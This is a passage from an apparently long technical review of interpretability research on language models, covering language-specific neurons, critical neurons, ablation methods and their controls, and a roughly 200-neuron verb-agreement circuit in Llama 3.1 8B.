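|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
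| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |

Removing a language's own neurons lowered its score by 1.39 points on average, compared with 0.63 points for removing another language's neurons and almost nothing for removing random ones. The selected neurons clearly matter, but removing them harmed the intended language only about twice as much as other languages. Removing the Vietnamese neurons even harmed French and Spanish slightly more than Vietnamese.

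Verma and colleagues found a similar effect on perplexity in Llama 3.2 1B. When they zeroed the Hindi neurons that LAPE had selected from both normal and shuffled text, perplexity on Hindi rose to 2.79 times its normal value, compared with 1.06 times when they zeroed random neurons. For English, the figures were 1.12 and 0.95.

On multiple-choice tests, however, Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, found that zeroing LAPE's neurons for English or Vietnamese in Llama 2 7B did not lower accuracy in that language. Without the English neurons, the model still got 45.8% of English questions right, the same as before. Without the Vietnamese neurons, its accuracy on Vietnamese questions rose from 37.2% to 38.3%. Zeroing equally large random sets lowered English accuracy to 42.5% and Vietnamese accuracy to 36.0%.

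Le and Li's own method selects neurons by their contribution to the output. Removing its Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing among four options, but it also lowered English accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2%. Removing its Chinese neurons lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in Chinese, 2.1 in English and 3.8 in Vietnamese. So the method finds neurons that the model's performance depends on, but these results don't show that they matter for one language in particular.

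The kind of task may explain much of the disagreement. Mondal and colleagues zeroed the neurons LAPE selected in Llama 3.1 8B and ran two tests. In XNLI, the model only has to choose a label for whether one sentence follows from another, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. In XQuAD, the model has to write an answer taken from a passage in the language, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, 38% to 23% in Hindi and 56% to 33% in Chinese. Their conclusion that zeroing does not degrade performance significantly fits only the XNLI results.

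*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) describes a mechanism that would make such neurons matter most for writing. It proposes that early layers convert text into a representation that languages largely share, and late layers convert it back. Tezuka and Inoue ranked neurons by how far each one moves a sentence's vector towards the shared region or towards the region for one language. Among the 100 highest-ranked neurons of each kind in Llama 3 8B, those that move vectors back towards a language were more language-specific than those that move them towards the shared region. Some of these neurons therefore do seem necessary for producing a language, but the evidence that they are necessary for understanding it is much weaker.

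### Whether strengthening them helps

Strengthening the neurons, rather than zeroing them, can make a model write in the intended language more often, but not necessarily write it well. Kojima and colleagues fixed each language's 2,000 neurons at their typical values for that language and let the models write freely. The share of texts in the intended language rose from 9% to 88% in a small XGLM model, but only from 15% to 36% in Llama 2 7B. One of the Spanish texts was just a repetitive list of South American countries.

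Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 simple questions in one language and tried to make it answer in another. They multiplied the original language's neurons by zero and added each target-language neuron's average activation for that language to its current value. They call this "language arithmetics". With 5% of neurons selected, it worked in 55% of cases, compared with 43% when they replaced the current values with the averages.

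Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report success rates of about 90%, but by a much easier standard. They counted an intervention as successful if it made the answer in the target language more likely relative to the same answer in the original language, even if the model would still have chosen the original. By this measure, setting the English neurons of a Gemma 2 model to zero counted as steering it from Indonesian to English in 100% of cases.

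Improving performance is harder. Mondal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in other languages. During testing, they set the target language's neurons to their average or 90th-percentile value for that language. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with LAPE, measured by accuracy on XNLI and exactly correct answers on XQuAD.

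| Test and language | Unchanged | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41% | 40% | 31% |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38% | 40% | 36% |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56% | 10% | 3% |

The gains are small and inconsistent, and the score for Chinese question answering collapses. Strict marking explains part of the collapse, since a score that gives credit for partly correct answers fell only from 77.5 to 62.8 with average values. A second method, which selects neurons by how often they reach high values, gave a largely different set and raised the exact score for Chinese to 61%, but it didn't help consistently either.

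Mondal and colleagues also trained the language neurons. This gave 80.1% on Vietnamese XNLI, the same as training random neurons. They trained the attention layers in both cases, which may have left little room for improvement from training the neurons.

Rahmanisa and colleagues raised the neurons selected by LAPE to their highest values in six models. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they raised the neurons for the test's language or for another language.

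| Test | Own language | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Include-lite) | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Reasoning (XWinograd) | +0.2 | −5.5 |
| Reasoning (XCOPA) | −0.1 | −3.3 |

They emphasise gains of up to 10% for certain languages, but these are the best of many combinations, and the average gain is half a point or less. Gurgurov and colleagues report more positive results for their additive method, ranging from neutral effects to improvements of 10–20% on translation and three other tasks. Adding to a neuron's value preserves more of the original information than overwriting it, which may explain part of the difference.

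Some of the benefit may also come from keeping the model's answers in the right language. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the target language's neurons in Llama 2 70B, the share of answers in the language of the question rose from 70% to 96%, averaged over six languages. The average grade GPT-4 gave the answers rose only from 3.79 to 3.95, and the grade for Vietnamese fell.

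## Neurons whose removal breaks every task

If a language model needs a neuron to produce any sensible text, removing that neuron will harm its French, its arithmetic and its legal reasoning. A researcher who tests only one of these abilities can easily conclude that the neuron is specific to that ability. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found small groups of such neurons in all 21 models it studied, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

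### A handful of critical neurons

The search had two steps. Qin and colleagues took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its word vectors 100 times, and measured how much each neuron's activation changed on average:

$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|A_s^{\text{clean}} - A_{i,s}^{\text{noisy}}\right|$$

They then set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until the model's perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons, with a median of 5. The table shows how perplexity changed on a larger set of Wikipedia articles.

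| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 256,000, so the damaged Gemma-7B was far worse than guessing. The rise of "up to 20 orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract occurred in Gemma-7B, although the same sentence mentions a 72-billion-parameter model. Perplexity in that larger model rose about 2,200-fold.

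That was still enough to reduce its scores on seven benchmarks to zero. The same happened to Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored 44.4% on a test of general knowledge, 44.2% on mathematics and 28.8% on graduate-level science. When asked afterwards for the capital of France, it produced a row of backslashes. The science questions have four options, so a model that had lost only its knowledge of science would get about 25% by guessing.

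Most of the critical neurons were in the first or last layers, in down_proj, another name for the matrix $W_{\text{proj}}$. The "neurons" therefore seem to be coordinates of the MLP output rather than MLP neurons.

None of the four neurons was critical by itself. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity on the passages used for this test was 17.9 with all four neurons intact. Removing any one of them raised it to at most 18.5, removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, and removing all four raised it to 1.59 million. Any one of the four is therefore enough to prevent the collapse, so this is another case of redundancy that single ablations miss.

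### Earlier outliers

Researchers had seen similar effects before. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that BERT-base depends heavily on two of its 768 hidden dimensions, 308 and 381. Disabling both throughout the model raised its prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations in newer models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,500 and the median about 0.2. These massive activations always appear in the same two hidden dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Yu and colleagues (2025) traced a similar dependence to "super weights", single parameters in down_proj whose removal can badly damage a model.

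The critical neurons may be another sign of the same thing. Qin and colleagues say they ruled out outliers in scale because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision, but that result rules out only rounding errors. The neurons could still have unusually large values, and the importance score, like PROBELESS, favours such neurons.

Another of their experiments also suggests that large values matter. In Llama-3.3-70B, setting the critical neurons' activations to zero raised perplexity from 5.5 to 3.85 million, but halving them raised it only to 6.1, and reversing their signs only to 25.8. If the model needed the information in these values, reversing them should do at least as much harm as deleting them, so it seems to depend mainly on the values being large.

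### What a random control leaves out

Researchers often support a claim that certain neurons serve a task by showing that ablating them destroys performance on the task, while ablating the same number of random neurons does not. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) began with this comparison in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*. They studied seven models and seven tasks, including legal questions from China, the United States and Switzerland, and counted coordinates inside both the MLP and attention blocks as neurons. For each task, they scored every neuron by its activation times the gradient of the right answer's probability, then set the top 0.5% to zero. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, where the top 0.5% for each task is 8,396 neurons.

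| Task | Unchanged | Selected neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese law | 68.4 | 0.1 | 66.5 |
| US law | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 |
| Swiss law | 24.0 | 4.6 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 86.4 | 0.2 | 84.7 |
| Medicine | 79.4 | 0.5 | 76.9 |
| Everyday physics | 87.5 | 0.8 | 84.1 |
| Translation | 90.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

When Onami and colleagues removed one task's neurons and tested the model on the other tasks, its scores fell close to zero on nearly all of them, so the seven sets of neurons in these results may not be specific to their tasks. The same happened in Qwen3-8B. In Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, most sets also broke nearly every task when removed, although removing the mathematics neurons mainly affected mathematics. Two Gemma models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were the only ones in which removing each set mostly harmed its own task.

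The physics questions have two options, so a model that knew no physics but could still answer would get about 50%. A score near zero, such as 0.8%, suggests that the model is not giving usable answers. One of the Gemma models scored 0.8% even before the team removed any neurons, so the test partly measures whether a model answers in the expected format.

Onami and colleagues then looked for neurons that were in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks. If the lists were unrelated, there would almost certainly be none. GPT-OSS-20B had none, Qwen3-14B had 474, and Llama 3.1 8B had 2,055, more than a third of each list. When the team excluded these shared neurons and removed only the rest of each list, the removal mainly harmed that list's own task in every model. This is good evidence that the models have neurons that matter more for some tasks than others, but the original lists also included neurons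 that every task needed.

The number of neurons that the lists share isn't enough to predict whether removing one list will break every task. In Gemma 3 12B, 14% of each list was shared, yet removing a full list mostly harmed one task. In Qwen3-14B, only 6% was shared, but removing a full list broke nearly every task. The length of the list also matters, since removing the top 1% of neurons instead of the top 0.5% reduced performance to nearly zero on all tasks.

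The evidence for neurons specific to law is weaker. The three legal lists overlapped more than most, and in three models removing the neurons on one list tended to lower scores on the other legal tests. But all three tests are multiple choice. In four models, the legal lists also overlapped substantially with the lists for medicine and everyday physics, whose tests are also multiple choice. Some of the shared neurons may therefore handle the question format rather than legal content.

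A random control can't distinguish these possibilities, because most neurons matter little for any task. Suppose a model has a million neurons and collapses only if it loses four particular ones. A random 0.5% of its neurons would include all four about once in 1.6 billion draws ($0.005^4$), so the random control would almost never reveal the problem. But the top 0.5% of a ranking for legal questions could easily include them. If the ranking scores neurons by activation times gradient, a neuron with an activation of 2,500 and a gradient of 0.001 scores 2.5, while one with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1, so the first neuron could rank near the top for every task.

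It isn't clear whether the shared neurons in the legal study are critical neurons like those Qin and colleagues found. The two studies used different models. Qin and colleagues also ranked neurons by gradient size alone, and removing the top 1,000 raised perplexity only modestly. Attribution scores may therefore miss the critical neurons and find others that are necessary for a narrower purpose, such as answering with a letter.

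Random controls can also be unstable. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing random neurons raised the score on Chinese law from 25.0% to 46.4% and lowered the score on Swiss law from 35.0% to 9.8%. Researchers need to draw several random sets to see how much the result varies.

### Controls that can show specificity

The most direct way to test whether neurons selected for one task are specific to it is to remove them and measure performance on several other tasks. Testing only one other task can be misleading, as BERT's outlier dimensions show. Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT on each task before disabling its outlier dimensions. The table gives the change in score for four of the nine tests.

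| Removed | Sentence similarity | Grammaticality | Inference | Matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 308 | −23.4 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Dimension 381 | −4.4 | −22.2 | −13.7 | −10.8 |
| Both | −44.1 | −32.3 | −27.9 | −13.0 |
| Two random dimensions | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The full set of tests shows that dimension 381 has much broader effects than the first two tests suggest. From those two alone, a reader could conclude that 381 detects bad grammar and that dimension 308 compares meanings. Removing both dimensions lowered the score on each of the nine tests by at least 8.6 points. However, when the team disabled both before training BERT on the tasks, BERT lost at most 2.9 points. BERT could therefore learn the tasks without these dimensions, although the versions trained with them depended on them.

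It also helps to test the target task after removing neurons identified for other tasks. If removing the medicine neurons harms legal reasoning as much as removing the law neurons does, the law neurons are not especially important to legal reasoning. The useful measure is then how much more a removal harms the target task than the other tasks.

Another control is to remove neurons from the same layer with similar activations. Sun and colleagues instead compared massive activations with an equal number of activations near the median, and found that removing the median ones did no harm. But setting 2,500 to zero is a much larger change than setting 0.2 to zero, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of what the neurons do from the effect of how large their activations are. A fair match may not exist, because so few activations are that large.

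Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, avoid this problem by matching the size of the change instead. They studied whole blocks in image classifiers, but researchers could adapt the idea to groups of neurons. They calculated how replacing a block's output with its mean would change each coordinate, then shuffled those changes among the coordinates and applied them at the same place. If the real change was (5, 0, −1), a shuffled version might be (0, −1, 5), which has the same total size but no longer matches what the block computed.

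In the smallest of the three MambaVision models, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, ablating a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did. The size and location of a change can therefore explain nearly all the damage in one model but not in another.

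Researchers should also check the model's fluency by measuring its perplexity on ordinary text and how often it gives a valid answer. A model that has lost only its knowledge of law should still write normal sentences and score at about chance on legal multiple-choice questions. If the model has started producing backslashes, a low score on those questions doesn't show that it has lost its knowledge of law.

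### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

Whether a neuron seems critical can depend entirely on what replaces its value. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) changed only the massive activations in a range of models, at the layer where these activations first appear. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia articles for six of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
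|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26.2 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The team calculated the means on a different collection of text, so these values are nearly constant whatever the input. Four of the models depend on the constant, but it carries no information about whether a question is about law or medicine. Zero ablation would rank such a neuron near the top for either subject, while mean ablation would rank it near the bottom. Mean ablation is the better guide here for a claim about a particular task, because it removes only the differences between inputs.

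The mean has to come from the right position in the text. Suppose a hidden dimension is 2,500 at the first token of a 4,096-token passage and about zero everywhere else. Its average over all tokens is about 0.6, so replacing the first value with this average is almost the same as setting it to zero. Owen and colleagues avoided this by calculating separate means for first tokens and later ones.

Even a correct mean can be an unnatural value. If a neuron is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, its mean of 5 never occurs, and later layers may respond to it in odd ways. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore distinguish two kinds of damage. Ablation deletes what a component conveyed about the input, but the replacement can also act as false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant $a^*$ that keeps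 the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\ v=a),\ M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(x;\ v=a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. A constant doesn't depend on the input, so fixing the component at any constant removes the same information. If zero does more damage than $a^*$, the extra damage must come from the choice of zero.

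Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the name-choosing task. The middle column of the table shows the damage from optimal ablation relative to the damage from each method, for the median component. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components agreed with a ranking based on values from similar prompts with different names. Those values are usually more natural replacements.

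| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this damage | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from the replacement value. The experiment did not cover single neurons, so these figures may not hold for them. But the correlation for zero ablation was low, so the choice of replacement value can change how components rank as well as their scores.

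Zero ablation can also make a circuit look larger than it is. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the missing ones were set to zero than when they were set to their mean values. Some of the extra components may only compensate for the zeros.

Optimal ablation takes more work because researchers must find a separate constant for each component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant for up to 1,000 training steps. Repeating this for hundreds of thousands of neurons would take a lot of compute, so mean ablation is often more practical.

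No replacement guarantees that the model will behave naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways the model does not normally use while still producing the result the researcher expected. The paper proposes a training penalty to reduce these departures. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that the penalty reduces them overall without targeting the harmful ones.

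### Lucky guesses and answer formats

Problems can also arise before any ablation, when researchers choose which answers to explain. A model that guesses on four-option questions will be right a quarter of the time. If researchers treat a correct guess as knowledge, they will give high attribution scores to whichever neurons happened to push the model towards the right letter.

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose NeuronLLM, a method to reduce this problem. It makes three versions of each question with the options in different orders, then adds up each MLP neuron's attribution scores across the three. A neuron that simply promotes the letter B should help when B is right and hurt when it is wrong, so its scores should partly cancel. When testing a model, the team counts a question as understood only if the model gets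 at least two of the three versions right.

This reduces lucky guesses but does not eliminate them. A model that guesses independently each time has a probability of

$$3 \times \left(\tfrac14\right)^2 \times \tfrac34 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^3 \approx 15.6\%$$

of passing, compared with 25% for a single question. Requiring all three answers to be right would lower this to 1.6%. Adding up the scores also doesn't guarantee consistency. A neuron that scores 0.9 on one version and 0 on the other two still beats one that scores 0.25 on all three.

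Li and colleagues did not test how much the shuffling helps by itself. Changing 100 neurons in Llama 2 7B with NeuronLLM lowered accuracy on four tasks by an average of 51.4% of its original value, compared with 34.6% for the best rival method. But the team used the same summed scores over shuffled questions for both methods, so the difference must come from other parts of NeuronLLM.

One of those parts deals with neurons that help the model answer with any letter at all. Shuffling can't rule them out because they score well in every order. To avoid selecting them, NeuronLLM compares the right option's probability with those of the other three options, instead of with the whole vocabulary. Li and colleagues also tested QRNCA, an earlier method that uses the whole vocabulary. In 272 of 300 questions about names, suppressing the neurons it selected lowered the probabilities of all four options.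 With NeuronLLM's combined intervention, which also strengthens neurons that work against the right answer, this happened in only 47 questions.

The legal study's attribution score also uses the probability of the right answer over the whole vocabulary. Neurons that make the model produce an option letter could therefore rank highly for law, medicine and everyday physics, which would help explain why removing them took some task scores below chance.

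## A grammar circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama

Removing neurons that every task needs reveals little about how a model does any one task. Arora and colleagues instead let a small set of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B work normally and fixed all the others at their average values. About 200 working neurons were enough for the model to choose between singular and plural verbs almost as well as before.

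This contradicted a common view among researchers who trace circuits. They had largely given up on neurons, because so many are polysemantic, and worked with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B might turn the layer's 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, each ideally with a single meaning. But an SAE needs its own training and does not reproduce the original numbers exactly. A circuit built from its features therefore includes an error term for what the features miss, which nobody can interpret. If neurons gave equally small circuits, researchers could avoid the extra training and the error.

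### Four tests of verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used a benchmark by Marks and colleagues (2025). Each prompt stops just before a verb and is paired with one that differs only in whether one noun is singular or plural.

| Task | Prompt and verb | Partner and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
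| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

In the last two tasks, another noun stands between the subject and the verb, so matching the verb to the nearest noun is unreliable.

For each task, the team scored every neuron on 300 pairs of prompts, averaged the scores and kept the k neurons with the highest averages. They then tested this circuit on 40 other pairs. Their measure $m$ was the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

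They measured $m$ in four conditions: in the full model $M$, with only the circuit $C$ working, with everything except the circuit working ($\bar C$), and with every neuron fixed at its average ($\varnothing$). Two scores summarise the results:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

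Suppose the right verb form leads by 4.5 in the full model and by 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average. If it leads by 4.1 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If it leads by 0.9 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Completeness matters because neurons can be redundant. If two neurons are copies and either is enough to produce the right verb, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But the rest of the model also produces the right verb because it contains the other copy, so completeness is 1 as well, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

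### Before or after the projection

Earlier circuit studies had usually compared SAE features with MLP outputs, the numbers that come out of the MLP's final projection. Arora and colleagues tested both MLP outputs and MLP neurons, the numbers that go into that projection. Using integrated gradients for both, they found that circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar faithfulness and completeness. The neuron circuits were smaller even though Llama 3.1 8B has more neurons to search, with about 459,000 MLP neurons and 131,000 MLP outputs at each word.

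The projection can make one effect look like thousands, because each MLP neuron's column of weights has an entry for every one of the layer's 4,096 outputs. A single active neuron therefore slightly changes most or all of them. If all the changes were the same size, a circuit with 100 of those outputs would include only 2.4% of the neuron's contribution.

Arora and colleagues give a similar explanation, that MLP neurons have a privileged basis and MLP outputs do not. Consistent with this, the attribution scores of MLP neurons varied more than those of MLP outputs and had more extreme outliers, so a few top neurons accounted for a larger share of the total effect. The highest-scoring MLP neurons also came from many layers, whereas the highest-scoring MLP outputs were mostly in the last two.

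Some of the most discouraging evidence about neurons, including the shifting themes of BERT's neuron 221, comes from hidden dimensions, which have no privileged basis. MLP neurons might have given better results in the same test.

### Relevance patching

With integrated gradients, MLP neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the scoring method to relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues (2025) developed at the same time. RelP multiplies activations by gradients, but it calculates the gradients as if certain parts of the model were constant:

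1. Run the model on the prompt as usual and store its activations.
2. Llama repeatedly normalises a word's vector by dividing it by its root mean square, a measure of its typical size. Treat this divisor as a constant.
3. The nonlinearity SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by $\sigma(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. Treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.
4. Each attention head has weights that determine how much information it takes from each word. Treat these as constants.
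5. Where the gated MLP multiplies its two lists of numbers, halve the gradient that flows back to each list.
6. Calculate the gradient of $m$ in one backward pass, and multiply it by the difference between the neuron's activations on the prompt $x$ and its partner $x'$:

$$\text{RelP}_v = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v}$$

Holding some terms constant corrects specific errors in ordinary gradients. For example, SiLU has its lowest value, −0.28, at $x = -1.28$. The curve is flat there, so the gradient and the score are both zero, even though raising $x$ to 0 would change the output by 0.28. Holding $\sigma(x)$ fixed at 0.22 gives the correct score of −1.28 × 0.22, or −0.28.

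Normalisation causes a more general error. Doubling every number in a vector also doubles the divisor, so the result stays the same. If the baseline is zero, the vector's activation-times-gradient scores therefore add up to zero, however much the vector matters. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a divisor of 3.54, so its first number becomes 0.85 after normalisation. With ordinary gradients, the 3 gets a score of 0.54 for this result and the 4 gets −0.54. If the divisor is treated as a constant, the scores are 0.85 and 0.

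Halving the gradient prevents double counting. Suppose the two inputs to a gated neuron are 2 and 3. SiLU turns the 2 into 1.76, so the neuron's value is 1.76 × 3, or 5.28. With $\sigma$ held constant, multiplying each input by its gradient gives a score of 5.28, so the two scores add up to twice the neuron's value. Without the halving, an attribution would double every time it passed through an MLP.

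RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it gives a neuron no credit for changing which words a head attends to. However, Arora and colleagues ran their faithfulness and completeness tests on the original model, so if such neurons were essential, leaving them out of the circuit would have lowered the scores.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks, and roughly matched the SAE features. RelP helped only slightly with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and not at all with those trained on the residual stream. A researcher who had used only integrated gradients would have concluded that SAE features give smaller circuits than neurons, although the model, sentences and ablation were the same. When a study fails to find a small group of neurons for a task, the cause may be its scoring method or its choice of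 which coordinates to count as neurons.

On the MIB benchmark, where the aim is to find important attention heads and whole MLP blocks, RelP and a simpler gradient method both had an average error of 0.08 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.74 for random selection. RelP's advantage over simpler methods may therefore be limited to finer units such as neurons.

### What the 200 neurons leave out

The figure of 200 includes a neuron once for each word at which it matters. In the prepositional-phrase task, neuron 12056 in layer 19 scored highly at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", so it counts three times. The number of different neurons may therefore be well below 200.

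However, much of the model still works, including the attention blocks, which run normally because the circuit contains only MLP neurons. Only attention can carry information about "secretaries" forward to "cars", where the model predicts the verb. The ablated neurons are also set to their average values for sentences of the same kind, which can still convey that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons therefore supply the difference between singular and plural, but not everything the model needs to produce a verb.

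A circuit also includes connections, and there were far more of these than neurons. Starting with the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

The 40 test pairs use the same sentence patterns as the 300 pairs used to find the neurons, so the results don't show whether the same neurons handle agreement in questions or in long sentences from a novel. The scores are also averages over the 300 pairs, which may hide some differences in the neurons the model relies on from one sentence to the next.

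For many behaviours, it's hard to write matching pairs of prompts, so the team repeated the search without the partner prompts, comparing each activation with zero instead. MLP neurons again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. Both results held whether the team set ablated neurons to their average or to zero. But the sentences still came from the same four templates, and the test still compared the right verb form with the wrong one, so this is only a small step towards analysing ordinary text.

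The results were fairly similar in other models. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, circuits of MLP neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. In both Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B, the neuron circuits were similar in size to SAE circuits. Using an SAE with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference in the 2B model.

"Sparse" in these results means that a few neurons are enough for the task, which doesn't imply that each neuron has one clear meaning. The team examined 500 neurons from the prepositional-phrase task, using descriptions that a language model had written from each neuron's strongest activations. Some descriptions made sense, such as that of neuron 4140 in layer 17, which responds to plural nouns in several languages. The neuron with the highest score at "cars" was harder to sum up, because its activation is positive for the English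 word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns.

Other descriptions seemed to have nothing to do with grammar. For neuron 725 in layer 19, the description of positive activations mentions chemical production, and the description of negative activations lists French words such as "pourrait" (could), "va" (goes) and "a" (has). Those French words are all singular verb forms, so the neuron may well track grammatical number even though neither description mentions it. It could also be polysemantic, with only one role that matters here.

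The study compared the sizes of neuron and SAE circuits, but not how easy they are to understand. SAE features could still be the better choice if each one is easier to interpret than a neuron.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a case of two-step reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had found such steps in one of Anthropic's Claude models using cross-layer transcoders, which are trained replacements for a model's MLPs.

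In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, RelP identified 257 neurons for this question that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers. The team picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's first choice as their labels suggested. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the sixth group, for the general idea of a state, did not change the first choice.

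Scaling the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of 50 similar questions.

These interventions are good evidence that the labels roughly describe what the selected neurons do. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and the team chose them because they were easy to interpret. The study doesn't explain what the other 234 do.

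Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. Comparing activations with zero makes such neurons more likely to be included in a circuit. If a neuron has a value of 5 on every prompt, the difference between partner prompts is zero, and so is its score. Its difference from zero is 5, so with that comparison it can rank highly even though it carries no information about Dallas.

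The team also found interpretable neurons for arithmetic. Across 10,000 addition problems, they looked for neurons whose attribution scores identified sums ending in a particular digit. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron had an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. An AUROC of 0.1 is as informative as one of 0.9, because it means the neuron's scores are usually lower for sums ending in that digit.

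### Whether most neurons have one job

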